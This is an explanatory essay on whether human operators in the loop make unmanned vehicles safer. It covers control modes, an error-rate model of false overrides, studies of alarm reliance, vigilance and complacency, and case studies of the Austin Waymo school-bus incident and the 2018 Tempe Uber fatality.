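# Whether a Human in the Decision Loop Makes Unmanned Vehicles Safer

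## What keeping a human in the loop means

An unmanned vehicle operates with no one aboard controlling it. The category includes aerial drones, ground robots, drone boats and robotaxis, even when a robotaxi carries passengers. Software, which engineers call the agent, perceives the surroundings, plans a path and works the controls. Most of these vehicles also have an operator, a person who controls, advises or supervises the vehicle, usually from a distance. The operator is in the loop when he or she can affect the vehicle's decisions during the mission. An analyst who reads the logs afterward is not in the loop, even if the analyst's findings lead to later software changes.

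In *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008) argued that adding a human operator does not always make an unmanned vehicle safer. People make mistakes, so an operator does not guarantee the best performance or safety. An operator and an agent are also likely to conflict if they decide and act on the same resources at the same time. A resource is anything a task needs, such as the steering, battery energy, a permission or a piece of information. In their example, a drone's autopilot and operator try to move it in different directions at once, which could cause an accident.

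An operator and a vehicle can conflict even when neither is wrong. Passing a tree on either side is safe, but if one steers left and the other steers right, the combined path can hit the tree. Better training for the operator and better software for the vehicle would not, on their own, remove the problem. Someone also has to settle authority, meaning the rights that one party has over a resource relative to the other.

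There is a strong presumption that keeping a human in the loop helps, and Mercier and colleagues shared much of it. Agents are less reliable in uncertain surroundings, and human help improves their performance. The 2008 paper cited experiments by Michael Goodrich and colleagues in which a robot's performance dropped quickly once its operator neglected it. A similar view of road vehicles prevails today. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement among researchers and practitioners that current driving automation cannot handle every traffic situation that a human driver can, and remote staff are there to fill the gap.

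Everyone in this dispute accepts that human help can be useful. Mercier and colleagues objected that most studies of their time ignored the operator's own fallibility, and that most designs had the agent accept the operator's inputs without evaluating them. The objection is fair, but their 2008 paper is conceptual. They were still building the small ground robots on which they meant to test their ideas, so the paper doesn't measure how often operators help or hurt.

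### What the operator can do

"In the loop" covers several quite different jobs, and a good way to tell them apart is by what the vehicle does if the operator does nothing.

Under direct control, the operator works the steering, throttle and brakes from a distance, and if the operator does nothing, nobody is driving. For road vehicles, this is called remote driving. According to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, Tesla told US senator Edward Markey that its remote staff may take over a robotaxi at up to ten miles per hour once every other intervention has failed, for instance to move it out of a bad position. Remote driving puts heavy demands on the link and the operator, because signals take time to travel and a person looking at camera feeds may lack situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes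 next.

Most of the other jobs are forms of supervisory control, in which the operator sets goals for an agent, watches it and intervenes when needed, but does not steer continuously. One form is consent, where the agent proposes an action and waits for approval. For example, a driverless car stuck behind a parked van might propose crossing the lane marking to pass, and stay where it is until someone in a control centre approves. If the operator doesn't respond, the car is delayed, and perhaps the traffic behind it is too.

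Veto reverses the default, so the agent acts unless the operator stops it. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008), in *Premières pistes pour l'autonomie adaptative sans niveaux*, described a ground robot that works roughly this way. When its ultrasonic sensors detect an obstacle, the robot starts to go round it and informs the operator without stopping. The operator, whose video camera reaches farther, sees more obstacles on that side, takes manual control and goes round the other way. The human check is useful here because the operator can see obstacles that the robot's sensors can't yet detect. But the operator has to notice them in time, and for a moment the operator and the robot compete for control of the steering.

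In remote assistance, the vehicle requests help but continues to drive itself. Shi and colleagues quote the standard from the engineering body SAE International, which defines remote assistance as information or advice that a remote person gives a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, uses this arrangement. Tangermann's *It Turns Out Waymos Are Being Controlled by Workers in the Philippines* reports that the company has compared it to phoning a friend, and that its chief safety officer told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that the remote staff give guidance and do not drive. A small exception is a separate US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents and could move a stopped vehicle, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

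Remote assistance can be hard to distinguish from remote driving, because a worker who picks the lane or proposes a path has a lot of influence over where the car goes, even when the software does the steering. Shi and colleagues separate the two by how the vehicle uses the human input. The person is assisting if the software takes the input into its perception or planning and still does the driving, and is driving if the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators. The worker's equipment doesn't matter. For example, a worker who turns a steering wheel to show that a dark patch on the road is only a shadow is assisting if the software uses this only as the answer to a query.

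One person may also supervise several vehicles. Waymo has about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for about 3,000 robotaxis, or roughly one person for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Staff respond to requests from the cars rather than watching each one continuously. Waymo assigns each request to someone qualified to handle it, and the cars drive themselves between requests.

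A safety driver sits in a test vehicle to take over if the agent makes a mistake. The vehicle keeps driving unless the safety driver intervenes, so this safeguard depends on that person noticing the mistake. Tesla's early robotaxis in Austin carried someone in roughly this role, whom the company called a safety monitor. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, claimed that the cars now drove without one. Futurism relays a report from the news site Electrek that Tesla seemed to have moved the monitors to a second car, which followed the robotaxi for the whole trip. Someone in a following car can still watch the robotaxi but is much less able to take control of it.

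These jobs overlap. Shi and colleagues count consent to a proposed manoeuvre as a kind of remote assistance, and one worker may do several of these jobs in a shift. Almost every arrangement also has to allow for a lost link, an interruption of the data connection between operator and vehicle. That is why Mercier and colleagues wanted an agent that could complete the mission alone, though they thought real agents were unlikely to manage it.

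### Levels of automation

A scale of levels is the usual way to describe how much a machine does and how much a person does. The original ten-level scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Higher up, the computer offers options, then recommends one. At level five, it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level six, it tells the person what it will do in time for them to stop it, so consent and veto are only one level apart. At the top level, the computer decides and acts without the person.

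A single number can't describe how automated a machine is, because the machine may be very good at one part of a job and very bad at another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gave each of these four stages its own level of automation. A search drone might gather images and mark shapes that could be people by itself, leave its operator to choose where to look next, and then fly there on its own.

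Parasuraman and colleagues added that automation changes what the person does rather than simply replacing it. An operator whose drone flies itself has a new job, which is mostly watching. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) had already described such jobs as combining very high responsibility with very little to do.

SAE International has a separate scale for road vehicles, which grades driving systems from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much of the driving they can sustain. Waymo calls its system Level 4, meaning that it does all the driving within set areas and conditions and can bring itself to a safe stop without a driver. Waymo's cars still send requests for help to remote staff. Because the SAE level describes only the driving system, it doesn't cover what those staff do or how often they do it.

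Mercier and colleagues had a more basic objection to levels. Designers fix a limited number of them before the mission starts, and each one divides tasks between operator and agent in a set way. Real missions produce situations that fit none of them, and switching between levels causes its own problems. The French paper adds the case of an agent that ranks high on any scale because it can do sophisticated analysis and decision-making, but loses one of its basic functions to a fault. It then needs the operator as badly as a much simpler machine would.

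Their alternative was to drop levels and reassign tasks one at a time during the mission, based on who can do each one at that moment. In the ground robot example, the agent checks the operator's new heading, finds no danger in it, and rewrites its plan so that the operator steers while the agent helps with navigation information and side tasks. If the link fails, the agent takes back the steering and follows the updated plan.

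This scheme is more flexible than a few fixed modes, and it would make better use of both operator and agent if it worked. But with fixed modes, an operator can learn who does what and see at a glance which mode is on. Mercier and colleagues required that operator and agent both be aware of every reassignment and its effects. That demands a lot of a person in the middle of an emergency, and the 2008 papers included no experiment showing that people could manage it.

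### Safer than what?

An operator can improve a vehicle's safety while worsening its mission performance, or the reverse. Safety means avoiding harm to people and damage to or loss of the vehicle. Mission performance means whether the vehicle does its job, such as delivering a passenger or finding a fire, and how quickly and well it does it.

On January 12, 2026, in Austin, Texas, a human in the loop gave a driverless car the wrong answer. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car came towards a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car stopped, as Texas law required, and sent a prompt to remote assistance asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Novi,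 Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and nobody was hurt.

The answer helped mission performance by getting a stationary car moving, but it compromised safety by sending the car past a bus that was loading children. It comes close to what engineers call a false override, an intervention that replaces a correct machine decision with a wrong one, and differs only in that the car had requested help.

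Senator Markey's office questioned seven companies about their remote staff in early 2026 and reported that all seven claimed their driving systems would ignore dangerous advice. The office cited the Austin incident as a reason for doubt, and the doubt is reasonable. A vehicle can reject an instruction to drive into a wall because it can detect the wall. But it requests help when its own perception has failed to settle something, so it has much less to check the answer against. Shi and colleagues similarly warn that a car may disregard an object it has already detected if a remote worker tells it that the area is drivable.

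So did the human in the loop make the Waymo car less safe that morning? That depends on the alternative.

The operator made the car less safe than a vehicle that stays put when it is unsure, because the car had already stopped and would have committed no violation if it had waited for the bus to leave. But stopping when unsure has drawbacks as a general policy. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* recounts that robotaxis sat still in the middle of busy streets during a large power outage in San Francisco. A car in that position isn't completing its trip and may be a hazard to everybody else. An operator who gets it out of the way could improve both safety and performance.

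The answer is less clear when the comparison is with a person at the wheel. The Waymo and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus during that one stop. Four of the five went by before the remote worker replied, and the fifth followed the Waymo. A single bus stop is not enough to calculate how often human drivers break the law, but these five cases are evidence against assuming that a human driver would obviously have done better.

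The comparison with the same vehicle unsupervised is the hardest, because nobody knows what the car would have done without an answer. It might have waited, or it might have proceeded on its own. etn.se's *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp*, a Swedish report on the companies' replies to Markey, says that when a Waymo car requests help, it usually solves the problem before the assistant can respond. But there is little reason to assume the software would have handled this case correctly. The local school district had reported several cases of Waymo cars passing its buses, and a month before the January incident Waymo had issued a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB was still investigating when it published its account in March and had not determined a probable cause.

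Making the comparison properly requires knowing how often remote staff step in and what the vehicle would have done otherwise. None of the seven companies told Markey how often their staff intervene, and Tesla said the answer would reveal trade secrets.

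## When a human check removes more errors than it adds

Even if the seven companies had told Senator Markey how often their remote staff step in, that figure alone wouldn't show whether the staff make the cars safer, since an intervention can fix a mistake or cause one. Calculating the effect on safety requires three probabilities. The agent makes a wrong decision with probability p. When the agent is wrong, the operator corrects it with probability d. When the agent is right, the operator overrides it anyway, which is a false override, with probability f.

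Errors then reach the road in two ways. The operator fails to correct some of the agent's mistakes, which happens at a rate of p(1 − d), and spoils some of its correct decisions, which happens at a rate of (1 − p)f. The combined error rate is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Without an operator the error rate is simply p. So the operator reduces errors only if

pd > (1 − p)f

The check helps only if the operator removes more errors than he or she adds. The numbers of errors removed and added are equal when p = f/(d + f).

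In this invented example, a seemingly competent operator corrects 80% of the agent's errors (d = 0.8) and wrongly overrides 1% of its correct decisions (f = 0.01). The table shows how this operator changes the results of 10,000 decisions by three agents of different quality.

| Agent's error rate | Agent's errors | Errors the operator leaves | Errors the operator adds | Total with operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
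| 5% | 500 | 100 | 95 | 195 |
| 1% | 100 | 20 | 99 | 119 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2 | 100 | 102 |

The operator is equally skilled in every row, but the effect of the check depends on the agent. The operator cuts the worst agent's error rate from 5% to 1.95% but raises the best agent's from 0.1% to about 1.02%, roughly tenfold. The check breaks even when the agent's error rate, p, is near 1.2%.

### A better agent needs a better operator

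As the agent improves, the combined error rate approaches f. Halving the best agent's error rate, from 0.1% to 0.05%, would lower the combined rate only from about 1.02% to 1.01%, because the operator makes nearly all the remaining errors. For this operator to break even with the 0.1% agent, f would have to fall to about 0.08%, or one false override in 1,250 correct decisions.

This counts all errors as equally bad, even though a collision can kill someone and a needless stop on an empty street delays the car by a minute. Accounting for this means multiplying pd by the average harm of the errors the operator prevents, and (1 − p)f by the average harm of a false override. With the 0.1% agent, the operator is worth having if the errors prevented are at least 12.5 times as harmful as the errors added. That is plausible if the agent's mistakes are collisions and the operator's are needless stops,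 but much less plausible if the operator's mistakes send a stationary car into danger, as in the Austin school bus case.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a general version of this calculation for choosing between a person and a machine to detect failures. It requires the probability that each will miss a failure or raise a false alarm, the losses from wrong decisions and benefits of right ones, and how often failures occur. The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are harder to get because the errors that matter most are rare, which leaves few from which to estimate d.

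### Shared blind spots

A company that tests its operators on randomly chosen scenes may overestimate d, the share of the agent's own errors that they correct. Those errors are likely to cluster in glare, fog and strange road layouts, where a person looking at a camera feed may struggle too. An operator who spots 95% of hazards in the test might correct only 40% of the agent's errors. In that case, if f stays at 1%, break-even doubles to about 2.4%.

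The overlap can also be small. Software may mistake a shadow for an obstacle when no person would, and then d is close to one. It is also close to one for the ground robot of Mercier and colleagues, whose operator could see farther than its sensors. A second check helps most when the checker's information or weaknesses differ from the agent's.

An operator who sees the agent's answer before forming a view may lean towards it, and then repeat errors by the agent that they would have avoided working alone. So a fair measurement of d has to use the agent's real failures, shown to operators as they would see them on the job.

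### Consent, veto and referral

Consent and veto fail in different ways. If the operator falls asleep under veto, d and f are both zero, and the vehicle acts as it would have unsupervised. Under consent, a sleeping operator approves nothing, which blocks every action, right or wrong, so d and f are both one. The only harm is delay if the vehicle can wait safely, but a drone that is running out of battery or a car that has stopped on a level crossing can't. Consent also fails if the operator is awake but approves everything out of habit, because the vehicle still waits for approval but no errors are caught.

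In their simplest form, both arrangements have the operator review every decision. Alternatively, the agent can refer only the cases where its confidence is low, which is roughly how Waymo's cars use their remote staff. Referral raises p among the cases the operator sees. Suppose the 0.1% agent makes 10,000 decisions, 10 of them wrong, and refers 100 cases that include 8 of the 10 errors. Among those 100 cases, p is 8%, well above break-even. The operator from the table would leave 1.6 of the referred errors and add about 0.9. With the 2 errors the agent never referred, the total is about 4.5, compared with 10 for the agent alone and 102 if the operator reviewed everything.

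The example favors referral because it assumes that the operator is as reliable on referred cases as on ordinary ones, although referred cases are harder. If d fell to 0.5 and f rose to 10% among them, the total would be about 15 errors, and the agent would make fewer errors alone. Referral also can't catch errors that the agent makes with high confidence. It therefore depends on the agent detecting when it is likely to be wrong, and on the operator having knowledge that the agent lacks.

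### How readily the operator intervenes

The formula has separate terms for d and f, but in practice they rise and fall together. An operator who steps in at the slightest doubt will correct more errors but also spoil more good decisions, so telling operators to be more careful may raise both.

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how observers pick out rare events from noisy evidence, describes this trade-off. In each case, the observer has some amount of evidence that something is wrong. These amounts form two overlapping bell curves, one for cases where something is wrong and one for cases where nothing is. Sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The response threshold is the amount of evidence at which the observer acts. The base rate is how often something is wrong, which here is the agent's error rate, p.

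Separating accuracy from bias is useful because two operators with identical eyesight and training may behave very differently if one has a lower threshold. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) pointed out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that signal detection theory measures the two independently and applies equally to a person, a machine or both together.

The invented operator above, who catches 80% of errors and wrongly overrides 1% of correct decisions, has a sensitivity of about 3.2. That operator's threshold for overriding is far too low for an agent that errs once in a thousand decisions. If all errors are equally harmful, an operator with the same sensitivity and the best threshold would catch about 28% of the agent's errors and wrongly override about one in 12,000 correct decisions. The combined error rate would be about 0.08%, slightly lower than the agent's 0.1%.

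So an operator who does harm at one threshold can do some good at another. This is only slightly more hopeful than the table. Even at the best threshold, the operator reduces errors by only about a fifth and has to let nearly three-quarters of the agent's mistakes pass. An operator seems unlikely to learn to do this from experience, because the agent makes only one error in every thousand decisions.

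Many operators also work with an automated monitor, which watches a process and raises alerts that the operator confirms or rejects after examining the data. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement in factories, aircraft cockpits and power plant control rooms. They modelled the operator and the monitor as two noisy channels with partly correlated errors, so their model allows for both missing the same problem.

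Designers usually set an alarm's threshold to get the best mix of detections and false alarms from the alarm alone. In Sorkin and Woods's model, that setting isn't the best one for the alarm and operator together, because their performance depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the operator's way of monitoring. They concluded that designers could gain a lot by adjusting the alarm to the operator's workload.

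When hazards are rare, even an accurate alarm can be false most of the times it sounds. If one situation in a thousand is hazardous, and an alarm detects 99% of hazards but also sounds in 1% of safe situations, about 91% of its alarms will be false. An operator with nothing else to do can check them all, but a busy operator may start to check them late or stop checking them.

### Drone pilots with unreliable alarms

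*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tested how busy pilots respond to an unreliable alarm. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated drone to a series of targets and reported what they saw there. On the way they looked for small camouflaged objects, and they also watched gauges for system failures. Each pilot faced ten failures, some during easy flying and some while inspecting a target or object.

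One group had no alarm for the failures and another had a perfect one. Two groups had alarms that the researchers rated 60% reliable. One gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The researchers told pilots whether their alarm was perfect and, if it wasn't, which kind of error to expect.

During easy flying, every group detected every failure. These are the results when the pilots were busy:

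| Alarm | Failures detected | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 seconds |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 seconds |
| Mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 seconds |
| Mostly missed failures | 58% | 14.8 seconds |

A bad alarm was much worse than no alarm, and eye tracking showed part of the reason. Busy pilots with the perfect alarm looked at the gauges about 4.5 seconds after it sounded. Those with frequent false alarms took about 16 seconds, then spent several more seconds checking that the alarm was real. Wickens and colleagues call this a loss of compliance, meaning that pilots became less willing to act when the alarm sounded.

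The alarm's misses mainly reduced pilots' reliance on it, meaning their willingness to leave the gauges alone while it was silent. Pilots with the miss-prone alarm still looked quickly when it sounded. But during easy flying they spent 18.6% of their viewing time on the gauges, compared with 13% for pilots who had no alarm. They also found fewer of the camouflaged objects, though this difference was only marginally significant.

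The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had only about ten pilots and there were few failures. An alarm that is wrong this often is also unusually poor. Wickens and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that automation of this kind stops being useful below about 70% reliability. The difference between easy and busy flying is more interesting for unmanned vehicles, because it means that d depends on workload as well as on the person, and a test in quiet conditions can greatly overstate it.

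*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), a follow-up study, comes close to measuring d and f directly. In a laboratory task with no simulated drone, 32 undergraduates used a joystick to track a moving target while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Half of the 80 scored trials contained a real failure, and for three of the four groups a synthesised voice announced failures, correctly or not.

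Participants whose aid gave 32 false alarms rejected 65% of them, and overruled the aid in 7% to 8% of the cases where it was right. Participants whose aid missed 32 failures caught 95% of them, but also reported failures in 18% of the trials where the aid was correctly silent. Each of these aids was wrong 40% of the time on its own. With these figures, the formula gives combined error rates of about 18% for the false-alarm aid and 11% for the miss-prone one. The human check therefore removed far more errors than it added, as expected with aids that were wrong so often.

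In the group with the perfect aid, participants failed to report 4% of the failures it announced and reported failures in 7% of the trials where it correctly announced none. Following the aid would have produced no errors, but participants made them in about 5.5% of trials. This is the minimum error rate set by f, although some of these errors may have been badly timed key presses rather than disagreements with the aid. The participants were also undergraduates using a joystick, so their results are a poor guide to the size of f in a robotaxi control centre.

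Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms hurt performance more than misses did overall. False alarms slowed responses to real alarms and made people worse at tracking while the alarm was silent. Designers have generally preferred alarms that sound too often, presumably because a missed hazard does more harm than an unnecessary glance. These experiments suggest that the harm from these glances accumulates, and that an oversensitive alarm can cause people to miss the hazards it was meant to help them catch.

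### Does adding a person help in general?

The broadest evidence comes from research on subjects other than vehicles. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

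On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07, where g is the difference between averages in standard deviations). They did much better than people working alone (g = 0.64).

The results varied widely, depending most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The second result is the relevant one for a good driving system, because the AI was already better at the task than the person added to it.

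Two tasks from one of the pooled papers show this pattern. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, slightly below the AI alone. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. In the formula, p was 27% for both tasks, so the difference came entirely from d and f. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. Showing people the AI's confidence, or an explanation of its answer, made no significant difference overall.

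These results may carry over only partly to vehicles. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. That is closer to consent, or to a remote assistant answering a query from a car, than to veto, where the operator first has to notice that there is anything to decide. Classifying a bird also doesn't involve a moving vehicle, a delayed video feed or a decision that must be made within two seconds. The AI's 27% error rate in those examples would be far too high for a robotaxi.

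The meta-analysis also left out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, which may include getting a car moving again when it can't proceed without help. Most of the experiments measured average accuracy, but Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person may be worth including, even alongside a more accurate AI, if that person prevents rare but very serious errors. The direction of the result is relevant to vehicles, but −0.23 is not an estimate of how much an operator changes a drone's performance.

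*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the experiments made it harder for people to learn how to adapt to the AI. This objection is plausible for vehicles, since a remote operator who does the job every day gets far more practice than someone in a short experiment. But practice only improves an operator's judgement if somebody tells them afterwards which of their overrides were wrong.

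*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, covered 420 papers on generative AI and found a similar pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. Excluding outlying experiments shrinks it to −0.20. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and people audited only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact values are best treated as provisional.

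Both syntheses offer some support for dividing the work over having a person check all of it. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the human and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with a loss or a large gain. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations with some division of labour came closer to outperforming both the human alone and the AI alone, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison is exploratory and doesn't establish cause. Dividing a task in advance also differs from what a robotaxi does when it sends a person the cases it finds doubtful on the road.

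## Watching a vehicle that rarely fails

In practice, the share of errors an operator catches tends to fall as the agent improves, though the arithmetic so far has treated it as fixed. Suppose an agent makes one decision a minute that is worth checking, and gets one in a thousand wrong. Its operator will wait about 17 hours, or two full working days, for an error. The operator has no reason to intervene during that time, and then may have two seconds to act.

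In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers couldn't automate. That usually includes watching the automation for failures, which people do badly.

### Why attention drifts

Vigilance is the ability to keep looking for something that seldom appears. Bainbridge cited laboratory research which found that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

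Complacency develops over a longer period, and a break doesn't cure it. After enough checks that find nothing wrong with the automation, the operator starts to check less often. This is fairly sensible if 999 checks in a thousand find nothing, but the operator gets no warning before the one that would find a failure. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviews research on complacency in air traffic control, aviation and shipping. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so the operator of a more reliable system is more likely to be complacent. Complacency is weaker when the task is simple.

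An operator can also lose situation awareness while looking straight at the screen. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task in which a computer program took over some or all of the decisions. People had less situation awareness under full automation than when they did the task themselves, and those with low awareness took longer to decide once the program failed. Endsley and Kiris mostly blamed the shift from active to passive thinking. For example, an operator who no longer chooses the route doesn't have to know where the junctions are.

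Manual skill fades too. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may no longer be good at controlling the system by hand. The operator also usually has to take over when something has gone wrong and control is hardest. The most reliable systems give operators the least practice, so she thought they might need the most spending on training.

In an emergency, the operator notices the hazard late, needs extra time to work out what is happening, and then carries out the manoeuvre less well than someone who drives every day.

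### The lumberjack effect

If this account is right, more automation should help while it works and hurt when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defended the idea against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. DOA, or degree of automation, is how many stages of a job the machine handles and how much of each. Their main evidence was a meta-analysis Onnasch had led in 2014, which covered 18 experiments.

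Few of those experiments reported ordinary effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result. The numbers below are averages of Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that ranges from −1 to 1.

| As the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
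| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The benefit in routine conditions is the firmest result. The loss after a failure was statistically significant. The loss of situation awareness was barely significant, with a loss in five experiments, no effect in four and a gain in two. The workload result was not significant. Tau measures only how consistently two rankings agree, so −0.34 can't be converted into seconds of delay or a number of missed hazards.

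The pattern was much stronger in six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do, with a tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a failure. Onnasch's team found this by searching for explanations afterwards in a small subset of the data, so it needs independent confirmation. It is still relevant because a self-driving vehicle not only analyses the scene but also chooses the manoeuvre and carries it out.

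The obvious weakness is that the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. The only experiment in which routine performance got worse with more automation used a drone routing task, so the average may not apply to drones.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the effect in expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. They found no support for it and concluded that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human-machine systems". In another exchange, they argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so nobody should expect experiments on simple systems to predict performance in complex ones.

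Wickens and colleagues had five objections. The simulated failures were faults in the plant, such as a valve that wouldn't close, while the automation meant to help the operators kept working. The measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, when it should have tested whether they knew the current values. Operators did rate themselves as more out of the loop with more automation. The study may have had too few crews to detect a difference, and it didn't measure routine performance to compare with performance after a failure.

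The valve objection seems to refute the strong version of the critics' claim, because an operator whose aid still works during an emergency hasn't lost anything. But Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in realistic settings, and they call the effect's relevance to such settings an open question.

Research on ordinary cars is also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more with partial automation, while others didn't. A 2014 review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, offers a partial explanation. Drivers with automation had worse situation awareness than manual drivers if they were also doing something unrelated to driving, and highly automated cars give them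 more opportunity to do so. Much of the danger may therefore come from drivers turning the attention that automation frees to other tasks.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane road. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself. Uber's procedures required the safety driver to watch the road with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake. According to the NTSB, her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip.

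The car's logs and its inward-facing camera give an unusually complete account of the last six seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman; software classifies her as a vehicle that is not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
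| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, then predicts that it will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "unknown", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Returns to "bicycle", now fully in the car's path; holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
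| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected the woman early enough but never correctly predicted her path, because it discarded her previous positions each time it reclassified her. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that pedestrians did this, since it trained its safety drivers to watch for them.

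Two braking systems could have helped. One was Uber's own software, which could brake hard. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so they had the software wait one second after detecting an emergency, to check the hazard again or let the safety driver take over. The software didn't alert her when that second began. If the hardest braking it allowed could no longer prevent the crash, it wouldn't brake hard just to reduce the speed of impact.

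The other system was Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies thought their radars would interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in an independent test on a closed course, a standard XC90 also avoided a dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

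An attentive driver would probably have prevented the death as well. The woman was in clear view once the car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and hard braking at any time in the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car before it reached her. The person whose job was to correct the car's errors was looking at the bottom of the centre console.

The safety driver had looked down there for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the previous loop of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the street where the crash later happened, and nothing had gone wrong.

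The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. That is plausible, since she had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. But the stream started a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention didn't fade gradually over the trip. She was also deliberately breaking a rule against using phones.

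Investigators put much of the blame on Uber. The Board listed inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of safety drivers and a lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Uber had gone from two people per car to one about five months before the crash. It had cameras pointing at its safety drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In the recordings they did watch in the 11 months to February 2018, they found that 18 safety drivers had broken the phone rule. Uber retrained nine of them and fired the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

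Uber had switched off or restricted the automatic safeguards, relied on one person in their place, and hardly checked whether that person was watching.

### Four hours with almost nothing to do

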